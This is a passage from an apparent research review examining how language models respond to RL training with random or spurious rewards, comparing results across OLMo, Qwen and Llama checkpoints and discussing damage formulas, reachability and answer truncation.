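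The theoretical model is better at explaining why some curves are steadier. Chen and colleagues observed noticeably smoother curves for models that started near 70 per cent than for those that started near 50. But the predicted effect is small, since moving from 50 to 70 per cent reduces the standard deviation of the damage by only 8 per cent. A simpler explanation for smoother curves near the top of the scale is that the same disturbance changes accuracy less there. A small shift in a model's log-odds of success changes its accuracy $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

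Training on hard problems also tests the formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made erratic progress when it trained on past AIME problems. If it solved about 2 in 16 of them, the formula would predict progress as steady as that of a model that solved 14 in 16.

### Which errors make up the damage?

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about false positives (wrong answers that are rewarded) and false negatives (correct answers that are not). Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each of 16 answers is rewarded. If 8 answers are correct, there are four false positives and four false negatives on average. If 12 are correct, the averages are two false positives and six false negatives. The expected total is eight errors in both cases, but the stronger model has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

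The theorem divides groups by whether they contain more false positives or more false negatives. When a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones, the groups with more false positives account for less of the total damage, and their share shrinks as the model gets stronger.

The proof shows that false positives outnumber false negatives exactly when the coin flips give more than $n_c$ rewards. For 16 flips, the chance of that is 40 per cent if $n_c$ is 8, 1.1 per cent if it is 12 and 0.03 per cent if it is 14. By this measure, the average damage is $n_c n_i/G$ whether a group has mostly false positives or mostly false negatives.

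The theorem would matter more if false positives did more lasting harm than false negatives, and there is some evidence that they do. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, error-free rewards produced a score of 20.8. A checker with mostly false negatives produced 16.0, and an equally informative checker with mostly false positives produced 14.6. However, both checkers still favoured correct programs on average, which a coin flip does not do at any strength.

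Chen and colleagues also tried groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16. Most runs improved, though less steadily. They point out that in smaller groups, all the rollouts are more likely to receive the same reward, even when some answers are right and others wrong. But this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of 8, and these groups produce no gradient in GRPO, so they cannot directly harm the model.

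### Training two models on the same answers

The damage depends only on the rollouts and their rewards. Mao and colleagues tested whether the model being trained also matters. They used two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from five billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and rollout set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

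| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts, even though the number of wrongly rewarded answers was the same for both learners. But with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, nearly all of the advantage comes from one run that gained 66.5 points. The other 15 runs gained only 0.4 points on average. The result for the later checkpoint's own rollouts depends less on a single run, since the average gain is still 11.7 points without the best one.

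These results also count against the damage formula. The earlier checkpoint had an accuracy of 2.5 per cent and the later one 13.5 per cent, so the formula gives almost five times as much expected damage for the later checkpoint's rollouts, yet both learners gained more from them. Mao and colleagues say their experiment does not contradict the original analysis, which concerns models that train on their own fresh answers.

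Mao and colleagues propose that the gain depends on "reachability", the performance a model can reach through further training with a fixed budget and set of methods. A model may have useful abilities that its current score does not show. For example, two OLMo 2 checkpoints both started at 3.5 per cent, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 per cent.

Reachability is more a measurement than an explanation, because we find out how much a model can gain from random rewards by training it on them. But some independent evidence supports the idea. When Mao and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on worked solutions with the numbers masked, later checkpoints again responded most strongly, so the readiness to improve doesn't seem to be specific to GRPO.

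### Do the models with good habits gain?

The distilled Llama model fits Shao and colleagues' explanation as well as it fits Chen and colleagues'. DeepSeek's training made it stronger than the base model and also gave it new habits, so either change could explain why it gained from random rewards.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most common strategy, writing code, was also by far its more accurate one. If favoring an accurate strategy were enough, the model should have gained a lot from random rewards. It responded only weakly, which suggests that size or strength also matters.

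Random rewards can also make strong models worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 that had already learned from example answers. They used only 100 mathematics prompts and drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. Within 400 steps, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points.

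This model got worse even though it had been right 86 per cent of the time, and so must usually have favoured the correct answer. Clay and colleagues attribute the loss to the model becoming more certain of what it already tended to say, and they note that its entropy fell slightly. But greater certainty should have helped on GSM8K unless training strengthened habits that work badly there. Clipping would have had little effect, because training was fully on-policy, meaning that each batch came from the current model. The collapse may have been random drift in a harmful direction.

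*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports a similar loss. Its model solved 67.3 per cent of 300 test problems before training, about the same share as R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved on MATH-500. It solved 78.7 per cent after training on correct rewards but only 47.7 per cent after training on random ones. This was a single run, and random-reward runs vary widely, but it shows that a good starting score does not guarantee a gain.

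The outcome can also depend on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain by training it on 100 DeepScaleR problems. When they trained the same starting model on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The WildChat set was both broader and a hundred times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts' variety from that of their number.

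Clay and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that random rewards reinforce a model's likely answers because they land on those most often. This explanation leaves out the offsetting penalties for unrewarded answers, but their results are more convincing. With broad prompts, OLMo 3's entropy rose and its scores on all three tests eventually collapsed. Entropy rose first in the base model, later in the model trained on example answers, and last in the one also trained on preferences between answers. Further training before the random rewards may therefore delay the damage, even if it doesn't produce a gain.

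### Could more answers be finishing in time?

R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B write long solutions, which Chen and colleagues cut off at 8,192 tokens. A model that reaches this limit before giving its final answer gets no credit. Its score could therefore rise because it finishes more solutions within the limit, even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

Suppose the distilled Llama model gets 85 per cent of its finished answers right and all of its cut-off answers wrong. A score of 65.6 per cent would then mean that 23 per cent of its answers were cut off. Reducing that share to 10 per cent would raise the score to about 76.6 per cent, the peak of the unclipped run.

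Experiments with correct rewards show that the effect can be large. In *ERPO* (2026), models trained with two variants of GRPO were right in about 14 per cent of the answers they finished and less than 2 per cent of those cut off. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model first became more accurate by finishing more of its answers. The accuracy of the finished answers began to rise only after step 100.

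Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to finish, because a cut-off answer usually earns 0. Random rewards are equally likely for finished and unfinished answers. If training on them made the distilled models finish more often, the cause must have been drift or clipping.

Shorter answers are not always better, either. In *DLER* (2025), a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters gave shorter answers during GRPO training with a length limit, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. The average length of finished answers can also be misleading, because it leaves out answers that were cut off. In one of the *ERPO* runs, this average fell from 672 to 494 tokens while the share of cut-off answers rose from 6.8 to 47.5 per cent.

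Chen and colleagues don't report how long the answers were or how many reached the limit, so we can't tell whether this explanation holds for the distilled Llama model and QwQ. Retesting the models with a much higher limit would help settle this. The explanation is less likely to hold for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose solutions averaged about 600 tokens in Karan and Du's experiments, although that model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the limit.

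### Newer models and other tasks

Few experiments have used purely random rewards on newer models. Mao and colleagues found large gains in OLMo-3-7B, but only at later mid-training checkpoints than the ones where OLMo 2 first responded. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B improved substantially with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones at every checkpoint they tested. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that rewarding incorrect answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B's already high scores, while the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B stayed low. Rewarding incorrect answers pushes a model in a consistent direction, so this result doesn't show how Qwen3-8B would respond to random rewards.

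Models also differ in how well they tolerate partly random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on a share of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, although the rewards still favoured correct answers overall. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct likewise fell below its starting accuracy with spurious rewards on the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

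Most of the evidence outside mathematics comes from OLMo 2. Mao and colleagues trained its checkpoints on short Python problems and on questions that required looking up and combining invented facts. Random rewards again produced larger gains at later checkpoints, but the timing depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards already brought the model to 97.5 per cent on the lookup questions but only 8.5 per cent on arithmetic. On Python problems, correct and random rewards both began to help at checkpoints from mid-training. In *Rate or Fate?*, chance-level rewards barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's score on Python problems, so gains on code depend on the model, as they do on mathematics.
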